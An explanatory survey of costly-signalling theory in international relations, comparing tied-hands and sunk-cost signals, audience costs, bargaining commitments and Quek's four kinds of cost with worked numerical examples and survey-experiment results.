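Martin's model of international institutions shows how a treaty can bind some members but not others. Suppose a state gains 3 by breaking an agreement after its partner has cooperated. Keeping the agreement is worth 2 to a reliable state and 1 to an unreliable one, and both get 0 if the partner refuses to cooperate. Without a treaty, both would break the agreement. A treaty with a penalty of 1.5 cuts the gain from breaking the agreement to 1.5, so the reliable state now keeps it and the unreliable one still breaks it. Both are willing to sign because signing itself carries no penalty, so the partner cannot tell from the signature which kind of state it is dealing with.

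A larger penalty would not make the signature more informative. If the penalty were above 2, even the unreliable state would keep the agreement, and it would still sign because it would gain 1 by doing so. A penalty can separate reliable states from unreliable ones only if some states would rather not sign than either comply or incur the penalty.

Treaties can also sort states without binding them. Martin discusses von Stein's study of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which members agree to avoid certain currency restrictions. Von Stein found that the treaty screened out states that would have had difficulty complying, and had little further effect on those that signed. Martin attributes the sorting to the costs of joining, but notes that von Stein says little about what those costs are. A good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty ties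 its members' hands.

### Excuses and burnt bridges

A threat ties a leader's hands less tightly if the leader can back down and deny it. Suppose the penalty for backing down is 0.6, but a leader with a plausible excuse would suffer only 0.3. If everyone knows an excuse will be available, some low types will bluff. Schelling points out that vague terms can provide such an excuse. A party that demanded "proportionate contributions" can later argue about what that meant.

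A state may want to give its opponent an excuse to back down. *Untying Hands* examines three ways to make backing down easier for an opponent: counterthreats, reassurance and normative framing. Its experiments indicate that all three can reduce the public penalty for backing down. In the version of the deterrence game where low types lock themselves in, a low type with a penalty of 1.1 would fight, but it would yield if the challenger could reduce the penalty to 0.9. A low type that foresaw this would want a larger penalty from the start.

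A defender could avoid the problem by making retreat physically impossible. The lecture outline *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* lists burning bridges and delegation as ways to reduce one's freedom of action, and treats audience costs separately as a way to change payoffs. In the deterrence game, removing the option to yield works like an unlimited penalty, and any penalty of at least 1.02 has the same effect. If the challenger's value can be as high as 2.5, only high-type defenders will remove the option, so the challenger still learns something from that choice. If the challenger's value can be no higher than 1.5, low types will remove it too.

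Outside the game, voters can forgive a leader and a third party can cancel a bet, but nobody can rebuild a bridge in the middle of a battle. Destroying the bridge is therefore a more secure commitment, but also a more dangerous one if circumstances change. Suppose the defender's cost of war unexpectedly rises from 1.5 to 4, so that even the high type would lose 2.2 by fighting. If the penalty for backing down were 0.6, it could back down and lose only that much, but if it had no way to yield, it would have to fight.

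Few real actions completely remove the option to back down. Schelling gives the example of stationing a small force where it cannot escape, which makes full resistance more likely, but the troops can still surrender. Similarly, a party that hands the decision to a machine, or to an agent with fixed instructions, has given up its choice only if it cannot intervene in time.

If both sides can bind themselves, they may do so at the same time. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter, where each offer becomes binding when its sender signs it. The buyer of the house might sign an offer of $16,000 while the seller's demand for $19,000 is still in the post. Neither could then change position, and the sale would fall through even though both wanted it.

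## Which signal serves the sender better, and which makes war more likely

In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though the ability to tie hands creates a greater risk of war. This average covers both resolved and unresolved leaders, so it is what a leader could expect before learning how much the issue mattered.

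Fearon suggested that this advantage may explain why many crises look like competitions in creating audience costs. Altman and Quek found a shortage of clear sunk-cost signals, which is consistent with his suggestion, although they explain the shortage differently. In Reich's model of long crises, by contrast, resolved states send neither signal, and rivals take a state's investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation.

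### What the results assume

The appendix *How the Game Changes Across Different Signaling Mechanisms* sets out Fearon's game, which is very close to the deterrence game, with a single challenge and no offers. But in Fearon's game the defender can choose a signal of any size, and the defender's value can be any positive number, while the deterrence game allows only two values.

The absence of bluffing depends on the sender being free to choose the size of the signal, and on the signal either only sinking costs or only tying hands. Slantchev (2005) found in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that bluffing becomes possible when mobilisation does both.

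Tying hands serves the defender better than sinking costs because the defender incurs the penalty only if it backs down. This holds provided that the challenger knows about the penalty and the defender foresees it.

The extra risk of war also requires that some defenders that would otherwise have yielded lock themselves into fighting, and that some challengers be willing to attack a defender that is certain to fight. If no challenger in the deterrence game valued the good at more than 1, both types of defender could bind themselves without being attacked.

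### The comparison in numbers

When the challenger's value lies between 0 and 2.5 and half of all defenders are the high type, either signal separates the types, so the probability of war is 0.30 whichever one the high type uses. The high type expects a payoff of 1.38 if it ties its hands, but only 1.06 if it sinks the 0.32 needed to separate itself from the low type. The low type gets nothing in either case, so the defender's average payoff is 0.69 with tied hands and 0.53 with sunk costs.

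The numbers thus reproduce Fearon's ranking of the payoffs but not the difference in the risk of war, because a game with only two types has nobody in the middle. Consider a defender that values the good at 2. It would lose 0.3 in a war, so it would normally yield. But if it tied its hands with a penalty of 0.6, it would fight, and it would expect

0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.62.

That is better than staying silent and losing the good for certain. The same is true of any defender whose value is between about 1.18 and 2.5.

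Suppose the defender's three types, with values of 3, 2 and 0.8, are equally common. With tied hands, the top two types fight if attacked, and the probability of war is 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40. With sunk costs, only the top type fights, and the probability is 0.20, but that type has to spend 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to stop the middle one from copying it. Tying hands gives the defender a much higher average payoff, about 0.67 compared with 0.19 for sunk costs, but doubles the risk of war.

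Lock-in can have the same effect with two types if the challenger values the good less. Suppose the challenger's value lies between 0 and 1.5, so that a believable threat deters two thirds of challengers. The high type must sink costs of 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.533 to separate itself from the low type, which leaves it with 2.1 − 0.533 = 1.567. The average over both types is 0.78. With tied hands, the high type keeps 2.1 and the low type locks itself in for an expected payoff of 0.193, so the average is 1.15. War is twice as likely as with sunk costs, because the third of challengers that still attack meet resistance from every defender.

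| | Sinking costs | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger's value from 0 to 2.5** | | |
| Defender's expected payoff | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Probability of war | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Challenger's value from 0 to 1.5** | | |
| Defender's expected payoff | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| Probability of war | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The defender gains 0.36 in the second case. Most of this comes from high types no longer spending 0.533, which saves the defender 0.27 on average, and the rest comes from low types locking themselves in. The challenger loses almost exactly as much. Its expected payoff falls from 0.39 to 0.03 because it can no longer take the good from low types without a fight. So the defender's preference for tying hands is a poor guide to what would be best for both sides together, and third parties who suffer from the war would have reason to prefer sunk costs.

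Fearon's claim about war compares tied hands with sunk costs. Compared with no signals at all, tied hands can make war more or less likely. With the challenger's value between 0 and 1.5, the probability of war would be 0.40 without signals, and lower even if every defender locked itself in. If only one defender in five were of the high type, however, the probability would be 0.19 without signals and 0.33 with lock-in, and most of the defenders that fought after locking in would otherwise have yielded.

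Sawada and colleagues prove the ranking for a general version of the game with two types. If the defender can create a penalty large enough either to separate the types or to lock in the low type, it does better by tying its hands than by sinking costs, regardless of how common high types are. War is at least as likely with tied hands as with sunk costs, and strictly more likely if low types lock themselves in and some challengers cannot be deterred.

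### When the penalty has a ceiling

Voters may care too little about a broken threat to impose the penalty the defender needs. Suppose that the largest penalty the defender can create is 0.2, with the challenger's value again between 0 and 2.5. Two out of five low types bluff, as the previous section explained, and a threat deters only 20 per cent of challengers. The high type expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.84 and the low type expects 0, so the defender's average payoff falls to 0.42, less than the 0.53 from sinking costs. The probability of war rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

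These wars have a different cause from those that follow lock-in, because low types still yield when attacked. The extra wars occur when a challenger that values the good at between 0.5 and 1 attacks in the hope of exposing a bluff but ends up fighting a high type.

| Largest possible penalty | Low types that bluff | Probability of war | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no signal) | – | 0.443 | 0.350 |
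| 0.1 | All | 0.443 | 0.306 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.400 | 0.420 |
| 0.4 | 8% | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| 0.533 or more | None | 0.300 | 0.690 |
| *Sunk costs, for comparison* | *None* | *0.300* | *0.530* |

A very small penalty is worse for the defender than none. When the ceiling is 0.1, both types make the threat, so the challenger learns nothing from it, and low types still incur the penalty when they back down. They would all be better off if nobody made threats. But a defender that stayed silent on its own would look like a low type and would certainly be attacked, so no low type gains by stopping. In this example, the defender would rather have no audience than one whose maximum penalty is below about 0.14.

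A ceiling on the penalty does not always reverse Fearon's ranking. If the ceiling is 0.4, a few low types bluff, but the defender still expects 0.60 from tying hands, more than from sinking costs. The two signals are equally good for the defender when the ceiling is about 0.31. Sawada and colleagues show that below this level, the better signal depends on how common high types are. With a ceiling of 0.2, sinking costs is better if fewer than about 85 per cent of defenders are high types. Above that share, tying hands is better because nearly every defender would have to bear the sunk cost, while few would ever suffer the penalty for a failed bluff, and because the challenger is wary of any defender when it knows that most will fight.

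On war their result is simpler. Whenever the ceiling is too low either to separate the types or to lock in the low type, war is strictly more likely with tied hands than with sunk costs. (They also show that a defender able to commit itself to a signalling rule before learning its type does better with sunk costs than with a limited penalty, whatever the share of high types.)

Raising the ceiling can make war less likely and then suddenly more likely. When the challenger's value is at most 1.5, a ceiling of 0.6 gives a probability of war of 0.29. As the ceiling approaches 1.02, bluffing becomes rarer and the probability falls to 0.22. At 1.02 low types can lock themselves in, and the probability jumps to 0.33. The defender's payoff keeps rising, from 0.73 to 0.91 and then to 1.15. A defender that could choose the strength of its audience would therefore choose lock-in, even though a ceiling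 just below 1.02 would lead to a third fewer wars.

Earlier work had found parts of this pattern. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, consider an audience cost of fixed size, and Sawada and colleagues credit them with showing that the equilibrium moves from separation to semi-separation to pooling as that cost shrinks. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013), in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, questioned whether audience costs must be extremely large to have any effect, and found that limited ones can also reduce the risk of war, partly by giving a leader bargaining leverage. In the table, too, a moderate penalty can be better than none. A ceiling of 0.2 prevents some of the wars that would occur without signals, although sinking costs would prevent more.

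Evidence on which part of the table applies to real leaders is hard to collect. Leaders have good reason to avoid retreats that carry a large penalty, so the retreats that historians can observe will tend to carry small ones. Kurizaki and Whang tried to correct for this with a statistical model of the crisis, which let them estimate the penalties that leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. They found audience costs in various kinds of regime, with larger ones for democratic leaders, and concluded that the costs can be very large. Such estimates depend on leaders actually playing the game in the model. Sawada and colleagues read the wider literature differently and think that leaders can rarely create large audience costs.

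*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which also tries to estimate the penalties, concludes that larger audience costs would bring more peace worldwide because they discourage potential opponents from starting disputes. This is compatible with Fearon, who compared tied hands with sunk costs rather than large penalties with small ones. Raising the ceiling from 0.2 to 0.533 also makes war less likely in the first version of the deterrence game. In the second version, however, the benefit can disappear once penalties are large enough to lock low types in.

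### When the parties can make offers

All these comparisons leave out bargaining. In them, the defender either keeps the whole good or loses it, so a threat can only deter an attack. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, point out that models that explain war by private information usually let the parties divide the good, while models of how to signal that information usually do not. Yet most real disputes are over things like territory that can in principle be divided.

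If the parties can divide the good, a leader can use a public commitment to get a larger share. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, show that this works even when both sides know everything about each other and there is nothing to signal. In the simplest $100 example, fighting is worth $30 to each party, so both prefer any split that gives A between $30 and $70 to a fight. Suppose A arranges to lose $30 if it accepts less than $60. It would then rather fight than accept $59, which would leave it with $29. B should therefore concede $60, because the $40 it keeps is more than the $30 it expects from fighting. The commitment has raised the least A will accept from $30 to $60, which narrows the bargaining range from $30–70 to $60–70.

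The 2008 paper adds private information and examines whether a public commitment can still reveal resolve. In one version of the earlier $100 example, A makes a single demand without knowing B's cost of fighting. War is worth $45 to a tough B and $10 to a weak one, and A thinks them equally likely. A demands $90, which only the weak B accepts, so there is war half the time. B can now make a public commitment after learning its type and before A makes its demand.

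The tough B wants to make a commitment that the weak B would not copy. But A expects only $30 from fighting, so it will leave B as much as $70 if it has to. If the tough B commits to a share that A would still grant, such as $50, the weak B can make the same commitment, receive the same $50, and never pay the penalty for backing down. To distinguish itself, the tough B has to insist on more than $70, which A will refuse, and the two will fight. A then knows which type it is fighting, but the signal has failed to prevent the war. Tarar and Leventoğlu find that war occurs in this way in every separating equilibrium of their model.

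In the deterrence game, a bluffer gains only if the challenger stays away, and loses if the challenger attacks. In the bargaining game, a bluffer can receive a generous offer and accept it, so the penalty for giving way discourages bluffing much less.

A commitment can still prevent war if both types make the same moderate one. Suppose both commit to at least $25, with a penalty of $15 for accepting less. The weak B would now rather fight than keep less than $25, so A can demand at most $75 from it. Demanding $75 would bring A 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 30 = $52.50 on average, so A instead demands $55, which both types accept, and there is no war. Any shared commitment to a minimum between $20 and $45 has the same effect.

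| | No commitment | Both types commit to $25 |
|---|---|---|
| A's best demand | $90 | $55 |
| A's expected payoff | $60 | $55 |
| Weak B's payoff | $10 | $45 |
| Tough B's payoff | $45 | $45 |
| Probability of war | 0.5 | 0 |

In this case, A has learned nothing about B. It makes the smaller demand because it now gains too little from pushing the weak B hard to justify the risk of fighting the tough one. Only the weak type of B benefits. Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that public commitments are a tool for coercing opponents and generating resolve, and do not usefully reveal existing resolve unless the good is indivisible. They infer that democratic leaders may be better at extracting concessions without being better at proving their intentions.

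They leave open whether other signals would fail in the same way. In this example, sinking costs also fails. A leaves a tough B the $45 it could get by fighting, so the tough B would pay nothing for A to recognise it, while a weak B would pay up to $35 to pass for tough. Giving B more bargaining power does not solve the problem. Suppose A and B split equally what A believes they gain by avoiding war. B would then get $57.50 if A believed it was tough and $40 if A believed it was weak, so passing for tough would be worth $17.50 to the weak B. Recognition would be worth only $12.50 to the tough B, because it could still fight for $45 if A underestimated it.

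Sunk costs fail here for two reasons. B's types differ in their cost of fighting and not in how much they value the money, which already favours imitation by the weak type. The chance to settle adds to the problem, because a tough party that A underestimates can fall back on a war it does not much mind, while a weak party gains a larger share of the money by imitating it. The comparison between 0.53 and 0.69 therefore applies to disputes in which the challenger must either attack or leave the good alone, and should not be applied to negotiations about price or territory.

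### When both sides tie their hands

The discussion so far has assumed that only one side can commit itself. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009) find that when both sides use public commitments for leverage, war becomes an equilibrium outcome even though neither has private information.

The simplest $100 example helps show why. Suppose each party can commit to accepting no less than $60, with the same $30 penalty as before, and both must decide at the same time. If neither commits, they split the money equally.

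| | B commits | B does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | War: $30 each | A gets $60, B gets $40 |
| **A does not commit** | A gets $40, B gets $60 | $50 each |

When both commit, their demands add up to $120 and cannot both be met. An equal split would leave each with $50 − $30 = $20, so both prefer to fight. Each party therefore wants to commit only when the other does not. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits half the time. They go to war in a quarter of cases and expect $45 each, compared with $50 each if neither could commit. A party benefits from being able to tie its hands if the other cannot, but here both can, and both are worse off.

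The danger arises because the parties decide at the same time. If A commits first and B sees this, B does best to accept $40, and there is no war. Each party therefore has a reason to commit early, before it knows much about the dispute, and to make sure the other side has heard.

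## Signals that mix the two, and two further kinds of cost

Slantchev argues that mobilising troops sinks costs and ties hands at the same time. Mobilisation ties hands because the troops help to win a war, which raises the payoff from fighting. This stretches Fearon's definition of tied hands, in which a signal such as a public threat lowers the payoff from backing down by adding a penalty for it.

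In the deterrence game, a defender that values the good at 2 would lose 0.3 in a war. A penalty of 0.3 for backing down would make it willing to fight. Enough troops to raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 would also make it willing, since its payoff from war would then be 0.8 × 2 − 1.5 = 0.1. But the troops also reduce the challenger's payoff from war, from 0.4*v* − 0.4 to 0.2*v* − 0.4. A challenger that expects a fight will now attack only if it values the good at more than 2, rather than 1. If the challenger's value can be anything up to 2.5, the probability of an attack falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

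A penalty for backing down cannot make war worse for the challenger in this way, but a large enough penalty can make any defender fight. Troops cannot do this, because the low type would lose 0.7 even in a war it was certain to win.

### How mobilisation changes the predictions

In Slantchev's model, both sides know that the defender's territory is worth 0.6 to the defender. Only the challenger knows its value to the challenger, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The defender mobilises first, and the challenger then gives up or mobilises too. If the challenger mobilises, the defender can yield or stand firm, and if it stands firm, the challenger decides whether to attack. Each side pays for its troops in every outcome, and its chance of winning is roughly its share of all the troops. War costs the defender 0.2.

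Suppose first that war would cost the challenger 0.35. The defender mobilises only 0.07. Challengers that value the territory at 0.33 or more respond by mobilising 0.33, and the defender yields. Those with values between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, since they would back down if the defender stood firm. They make up 13 per cent of the challengers that mobilise.

The challenger's troops have made war so unattractive that the defender does not call the bluff. With less than one fifth of all the troops, the defender would lose about 0.09 by fighting. An 87 per cent chance of that loss roughly cancels out a 13 per cent chance of keeping 0.6.

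Some parties bluff in Slantchev's example, although Fearon had conjectured that leaders would still never bluff if sunk-cost signals also had military value. Unlike a penalty for backing down, extra troops cost resolved parties money too. Resolved parties therefore mobilise only enough to make the defender yield, and some less resolved parties can afford the same amount. The defender could prevent all bluffing by mobilising about 0.28 at the start, but this would cost it more than it gained. Nobody ever calls a bluff in Slantchev's model, and he suspects this is because only one side has private information.

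Now suppose that war would cost the challenger only 0.01. The defender mobilises 0.25, and the challenger would have to mobilise 0.50 to make it yield. The outcome depends on how much the challenger values the territory:

| Challenger's value | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Gives up | Defender keeps the territory |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | Mobilises less than 0.50 and attacks | War |
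| Above 0.55 | Mobilises 0.50 | Defender yields |

A challenger that values the territory at 0.5 would gain nothing by spending 0.50 to get it peacefully, but it can expect to gain about 0.03 if it mobilises about 0.10 and attacks. A challenger that values the territory at 0.8 gains 0.30 if it spends 0.50 and the defender yields, compared with an expected gain of about 0.14 from fighting.

The probability of war is 19 per cent, and all the wars involve challengers of middling resolve. But with either pure signal, the most resolved types are the ones sure to fight if deterrence fails. Peaceful outcomes can involve more troops than the wars, so a large mobilisation does not always mean that war is more likely.

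If the defender knew that the challenger's value was 0.5, it would mobilise about 0.37 and the challenger would give up. Because the defender does not know this value, it mobilises 0.25, which is too little to deter this challenger but enough that the defender would rather fight than hand over the territory. The challenger's own mobilisation then reveals its value, but by then neither side wants to back down. Slantchev notes that the two sides cannot negotiate at this point in his model. The war therefore results from earlier uncertainty, and the model does not explain why the two sides would refuse a bargain once they knew everything.

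An autocrat with no audience to punish a retreat can still mobilise troops. Slantchev concludes that audience costs do not by themselves show that democracies are better at signalling resolve.

### Four kinds of cost

Quek found two pure signals besides sinking costs and tying hands. He classifies a cost by when the sender incurs it and by whether it depends on what happens later, in particular whether the sender carries out its threat.

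| | Same cost whatever the sender does | Cost depends on whether the sender follows through |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays when it signals** | Sunk cost: burning banknotes | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment cost: maintaining a foreign base | Tied-hands cost: losing votes after backing down |

An *installment cost* is a future cost that the sender must pay whatever happens. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. The upkeep can cost more than the construction. Quek puts the total cost of specialised nuclear storage at existing European airbases at $384 million, and estimates that a base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain.

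If the sender cannot avoid the payments, they separate the types just as a sunk cost does, but they must be larger if the sender cares less about the future. A defender that treats a cost of 1 next year as equivalent to 0.8 now would have to commit to paying 0.40 next year to match a sunk cost of 0.32.

The sender may also be able to stop paying. Suppose a low type promises two payments of 0.16 but can cancel the second once the danger of an attack has passed. It then risks only 0.16 to gain 0.32, so it will bluff. Quek points out that such an installment cost needs a tied-hands cost to support it, such as a penalty for cancelling.

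A *reducible cost* is one that the sender incurs immediately but can offset later by carrying out the threat. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money now but reduce civilian losses if there is a war. Quek distinguishes this kind of cost from the military effect that Slantchev studied, because shelters may not improve the government's chance of winning. A government can also reduce the later cost of fighting by buying supplies in advance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received this report shortly before he proposed a settlement. He received other alarming reports at the same time, so it is hard to say how much this one influenced him.

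Quek's supplement adds reducible costs to Fearon's game. When the whole cost is reducible, the sender gets it back if it is attacked and fights, and loses it otherwise. In the deterrence game, a low type that bluffed would never recover the cost, so a payment of 0.32 is enough to deter it from bluffing, as with a sunk cost. The high type loses the 0.32 only in the 40 per cent of cases where the challenger stays away, so its expected payoff is 1.38 − 0.4 × 0.32 = 1.25.

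| Signal | Smallest amount that stops a low type from bluffing | High type's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 0.32 | 1.06 |
| Fully reducible cost | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Tied-hands cost | 0.533 | 1.38 |

The probability of war is 0.30 with all three. Quek suggests that reducible costs may carry less risk of war than tied hands in some games, and this is true in the version of the deterrence game where the challenger's value is at most 1.5. There, low types commit themselves to fighting by taking on a large enough penalty for backing down, but they would not do so with a reducible cost. A low type would have to pay at least 1.02 to make itself fight, which is more than the good is worth to it, and it would lose that money even if nobody attacked.

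The advantage disappears for a defender that values the good at 2. After paying 0.32, it would rather fight and recover the money than yield and lose it. A reducible cost would therefore commit it to fighting, as a penalty for backing down would.

### Is the list complete?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls Quek's scheme a logically valid decomposition of the possible costly signals. Two yes-or-no questions do give exactly four combinations. But whether a cost depends on later events is not quite a yes-or-no question, because it can depend on the challenger's actions as well as the defender's.

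Suppose a defender places troops where any attack will kill them, whether the defender then fights or yields. The defender bears this cost only if the challenger attacks, so it is not an installment cost, and bears it even when it fights, so it is not a penalty for backing down. In the deterrence game, a loss of 0.533 would be enough to stop a low type from bluffing, the same amount as with a tied-hands cost. But the high type would also suffer the loss whenever it was attacked, so its expected payoff would be only 1.06, the same as with a sunk cost. Quek's scheme would put this loss in the same category as tied hands, although the loss has no effect on whether the defender fights.

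The scheme also covers only costs to the sender. Troops can deter an attack by making war worse for the challenger, at no cost to the defender beyond the price of the troops. Patell and Guest separately discuss actions that remove an option altogether. They call these *foreclosure guarantees*, but also describe them as a very strong form of tying hands.

Quek looks at threats, whereas Patell and Guest apply the four kinds of cost to a promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not start a war to prevent such a threat. An aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one from being believed, because it could wait and then exploit its advantage. It would therefore accept any sunk or installment cost that a restrained state would. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising,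 because these give even an aggressive state a reason to keep its promise. But the state would have to put up more than it could gain by breaking the promise, which might be an enormous sum.

### Testing the four kinds on the public

In December 2017, Quek tested whether each kind of cost makes a threat more believable. He recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each person then read one description of what the threat cost X:

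- **Sunk cost:** X has paid a cost that it cannot recover.
- **Tied-hands cost:** X will pay a cost only if it does not fulfil the threat.
- **Installment cost:** X will pay a cost over time, whether or not it fulfils the threat.
- **Reducible cost:** X has paid a cost and will get the full value back if it fulfils the threat.

The cost was 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from 0 for "costless" to 10 for "extremely costly". Quek assigned people to the twelve versions at random, which put about 140 in each. They judged how likely X was to fulfil its threat if Z did not withdraw, and Quek converted the answers to a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

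| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with a free threat, a high cost raised the rating by 1.84 points if it was reducible, 0.85 if it was sunk and 0.46 if X would pay it only for backing down. The increase for installment costs was 0.35, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.147). A high installment cost got a higher rating than a low one (*p* = 0.040), but this is weaker evidence that paying in installments makes a threat more believable.

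A low reducible cost raised the rating by 0.93. The other three kinds got slightly lower ratings at a cost of 2 than at 0, but these differences could be due to chance. In the 2020 working paper, Quek wrote that "only" reducible costs can improve credibility when they are low. The published abstract leaves out "only". This wording is safer, because groups of 140 people are too small to rule out modest effects of the other kinds.

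The ratings for zero-cost threats show that the descriptions themselves influenced people. A cost of zero is the same under every rule, but the ratings ranged from 3.11 with the reducible description to 4.45 with the tied-hands one. People even rated the zero-cost tied-hands threat higher than the threat with a reducible cost of 2. Comparing different amounts of the same kind of cost is therefore safer than comparing one kind with another.

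A reducible cost of 2 helped and a penalty of 2 did not, even though in both cases X would be 2 better off if it fulfilled the threat. X's incentives at the moment of decision therefore do not explain the difference. Quek suggests that people may find it especially believable that X would want to recover money it had already spent, and that a sender looks half-hearted if it could have paid 10 but paid only 2. The experiment did not test either explanation.

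### Sorting the difficult cases

Many real signals combine several kinds of cost, so it helps to classify each part separately.

| Signal | Sunk | Installment | Reducible | Tied-hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops stationed abroad | Transport and construction | Upkeep | War costs paid in advance | Public anger if the government abandons them |
| Alliance treaty | Negotiations | Joint planning and exercises | Preparations that make a joint war cheaper | Damage to reputation if a member breaks its promise |
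| Refundable deposit | None | None | The deposit, if the sender gets it back only by fighting | The deposit, if the sender loses it only by backing down |
| Yearly subsidy to an ally | Payments already made | Payments the sender cannot cancel | None | None, unless a retreat brings a penalty |

Stationed troops are the hardest case, because they also affect who would win a war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO took command of about 40,000 troops in the eastern part of the alliance. NATO's secretary general called this a message to Moscow, as Sawada and colleagues recount. The troops could deter an attack by being expensive, by making NATO more willing to fight or by making it harder to defeat. If they do deter one, that does not show which of these mattered.

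Nuclear weapons on an ally's territory allow a somewhat cleaner comparison because, with long-range missiles available, they add little to the outcome of a war. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) studied such deployments from 1950 to 2000 and found that formal alliances with nuclear states appeared to deter attacks, but stationing nuclear weapons in the ally's territory did not add to the effect. This suggests that the treaty's tied-hands cost mattered more than the sunk and installment costs of the weapons. But governments have most reason to station weapons where they expect an attack, which could hide some of the benefit.

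A treaty's running costs can depend on what the state does, in which case they are not installment costs. Slantchev notes that in James Morrow's model of alliances, a state that gives way in a crisis does not incur the costs of the alliance, which makes giving way more attractive by comparison.

The effect of a deposit depends on what happens to the money if nobody attacks. If the sender gets it back only by fighting, it is a reducible cost, and a deposit of 0.32 separates the types in the deterrence game. If the sender gets it back unless it retreats, the deposit has to be 0.533 to separate them, but the high type always recovers it and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. The same distinction would apply to a deposit posted by a software agent. Patell and Guest class assets held in escrow as a reducible cost, but a state that got them back by keeping its promise would face the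 incentives of a tied-hands cost.

A yearly subsidy is an installment cost only to the extent that the sender is bound to keep paying it. If a legislature must approve the money each year, a challenger can treat past payments as sunk costs but should discount future ones by the chance that the legislature will stop them.

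## Audience-cost experiments: do people punish leaders who back down?

A public threat ties a leader's hands only if people would punish the leader for retreating, and political scientists have disagreed for thirty years about whether they would. Past crises are poor evidence, because leaders who expect punishment avoid retreating. Researchers therefore use survey experiments. They tell one group of people about a leader who makes a threat and abandons it, tell another group about a leader who never made a threat, and compare how much each group approves of the leader.

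### What past crises leave out

In the deterrence game, the historical record can make audience costs look smaller than they are. Suppose two countries each get into 100 disputes, half of them under a low-type leader. The penalty for backing down is 0.2 in the first country and 0.6 in the second. In the first, 20 of the 50 low types bluff, challengers attack 16 of those 20, and all 16 back down. In the second, no low type bluffs, so nobody backs down from a threat. A historian who collected every retreat would find 16, all from the country with the smaller penalty, and might conclude that audience costs are small.

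According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018), this problem led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate these costs with a model in which countries with larger audience costs start more disputes, because the penalty for backing down will keep them firm and so press the opponent to back down. If they are right, audience costs affect which disputes happen as well as how they end.

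Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, point out that an opponent may give way before a crisis begins if it knows that retreat would be too politically damaging for the other side's leader. Studies of past crises miss these cases, so they will tend to underestimate audience costs.

Comparing democracies with autocracies has not settled the matter either. Two statistical studies published in 2001 supported the idea that democracies make more effective threats. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) argued that the existing datasets were unsuitable for this question. They built a new dataset of military threats and their outcomes, and found no relationship between a country's type of government and the success of its threats. But we should expect this result both if neither kind of government faces audience costs and if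 both do.

### Staying out and backing down

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) avoided the selection problem by running experiments within public opinion surveys. American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In the "stay out" version, the president said the United States would not get involved, and it did not. In the "back down" version, the president threatened to push the invaders out but never sent troops. The invader conquered its neighbour in both versions. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president handled the situation.

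Tomz randomly assigned people to the versions, so the groups should have differed only in what they read. He also varied the story's details about the invader's government, motives and military strength, and about what the invasion meant for the United States. Without these details, someone who read about a threat might have assumed that the stakes were higher and disapproved of the retreat for that reason.

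Under a wide range of conditions, people thought worse of a president who backed down than of one who stayed out. The penalty grew with escalation, so a president who had taken action before retreating lost more approval than one who had only made a threat. This fits Fearon's 1994 model, in which the audience cost rises as a confrontation continues. But it is not a clean test, because someone who reads that American forces went into action and then withdrew may be angry about the wasted operation as well as the broken threat.

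Most of the later experiments also used Americans. When Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, counted 369 experimental studies in leading journals, they found that nearly 60 per cent had American subjects. They then repeated four well-known experiments, including the one on audience costs, in seven democracies, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not report only the results they liked. In the audience-cost experiment, 14,183 people took part in the comparison between staying out and backing down. These were the falls in approval, in points on the study's scale:

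| Country | Fall in approval after an empty threat |
|---|---|
| Germany | 0.91 |
| Brazil | 0.87 |
| Israel | 0.75 |
| Japan | 0.65 |
| United States | 0.64 |
| Nigeria | 0.52 |
| India | 0.29 |
| **All seven** | **0.66** |

In every country, including India, the fall was too large to be due to chance. This is strong evidence that people who read such a story disapprove of empty threats, and that Americans are not unusual in doing so.

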